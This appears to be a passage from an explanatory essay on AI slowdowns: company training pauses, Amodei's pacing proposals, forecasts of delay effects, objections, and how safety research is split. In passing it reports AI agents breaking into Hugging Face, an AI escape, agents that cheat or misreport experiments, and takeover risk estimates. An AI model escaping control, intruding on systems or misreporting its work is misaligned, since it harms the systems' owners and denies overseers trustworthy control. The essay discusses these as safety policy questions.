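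So far, companies have used pauses to repair their layers. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused again after the escape of 20 September. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that training resumed on 1 October with new safeguards, and that attempts to break OpenAI's research systems had uncovered previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

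Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a more general slowdown. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called for these ideas to become law.

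He also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety work and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

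Another of Amodei's proposals fits the sequence plan better. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts work on alignment and security. In the model above, such a delay lowers c without lowering a.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates of these measures' effects from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates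 from wide ranges, but they suggest that a company can pause one activity and still lose little time overall.

Christiano wants AI development to slow down now because otherwise nobody may be able to pause it later. He gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year on the current path, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Patel reports that Christiano proposes companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If a rival could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, the company building it could no longer risk stopping, even if it saw the system going wrong. Christiano also wants time to improve governance and risk assessment.

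Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing some of the research. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

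The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international halt. Its researchers published a draft agreement in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and ban research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips to check that countries complied. The halt would last until people could develop AI without catastrophic risk, however long it took to find a robust solution. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

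### Arguments against slowing down

Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he finds Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what comes next.

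The fear of losing a race limits how long a country can slow down alone. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause of that length might be enough to fix a sandbox or secure a data centre. If solving alignment takes many years, as Lifland thinks, it will also require an agreement with China.

A pause might also last too long. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that rapid progress depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long stop unlikely because people won't forget a technology that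 promises so much. She thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much.

Investors' reaction to Anthropic's delay gives wolajacy little support. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. But the delay was only six weeks, and a major stock index was adding the shares the same day, which forced some funds to buy them.

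Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company has really slowed down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on Anthropic's announcement, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run. The company also decides what counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Independent evaluators could help if they have enough access.

A badly designed pause could make progress more abrupt. If companies stop large training runs but keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models, the first large run after the pause may produce a bigger jump in capability than usual. Layers work least well when progress is sudden. This is a reason to limit research as well as large training runs, and to raise the limits gradually afterwards.

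### Dividing the research effort

Shapira worries that many small improvements to layers will occupy the people who could work on the central problem. A researcher who reduces sycophancy can show a better score within a week, while someone trying to describe a safe superintelligence may have nothing to show for years. Companies and funders that reward visible progress will therefore tend to choose the first kind of work. The opposing worry is that waiting for a full solution leaves near-term systems unprotected. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while protections the company already had were switched off, and theoretical research would not have switched them on.

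Anthropic's study suggests one way to ease the conflict. If agents can do more of the measurable work, people can move to questions that have no benchmark. Suppose 90 of 100 safety researchers work on layers and 10 look for a robust solution. If automation lets 60 people do the work of the 90, the other 30 can join the search, which then has 40 people instead of 10. The real saving would be smaller, because people would have to check the agents' work.

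Barak would protect safety work by always giving it a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power. The share would cover monitoring and repairs as well as research. The amount of computing power for safety would grow as companies built more data centres, and nobody would have to identify the right moment to switch from capabilities to safety. But fixing the share does not settle how much of it should go to long-term research, and urgent repairs could easily use up the whole share.

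Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, is trying to correct that imbalance from outside the companies. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed that the companies' combination of training, AI supervision and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. His new non-profit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected lines of research instead of choosing one.

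Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 study of the limits of human feedback, told Shapira in an interview that he supports a pause and would also halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. Shapira also wants a pause, but he objected to campaigning against alignment research as well.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argues for both restraint and safety research. He says safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to restrain AI when necessary. He supports a large effort to restrain AI, but disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to do almost nothing else. Even if alignment proves difficult, he thinks it is well worth learning how to make AI safe, especially automated alignment researchers.

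Both sides can use that work. Better ways to catch an agent that cheats or misreports an experiment would protect companies from the systems they run now. The search for a robust solution also needs these methods if AI will do most of the searching.
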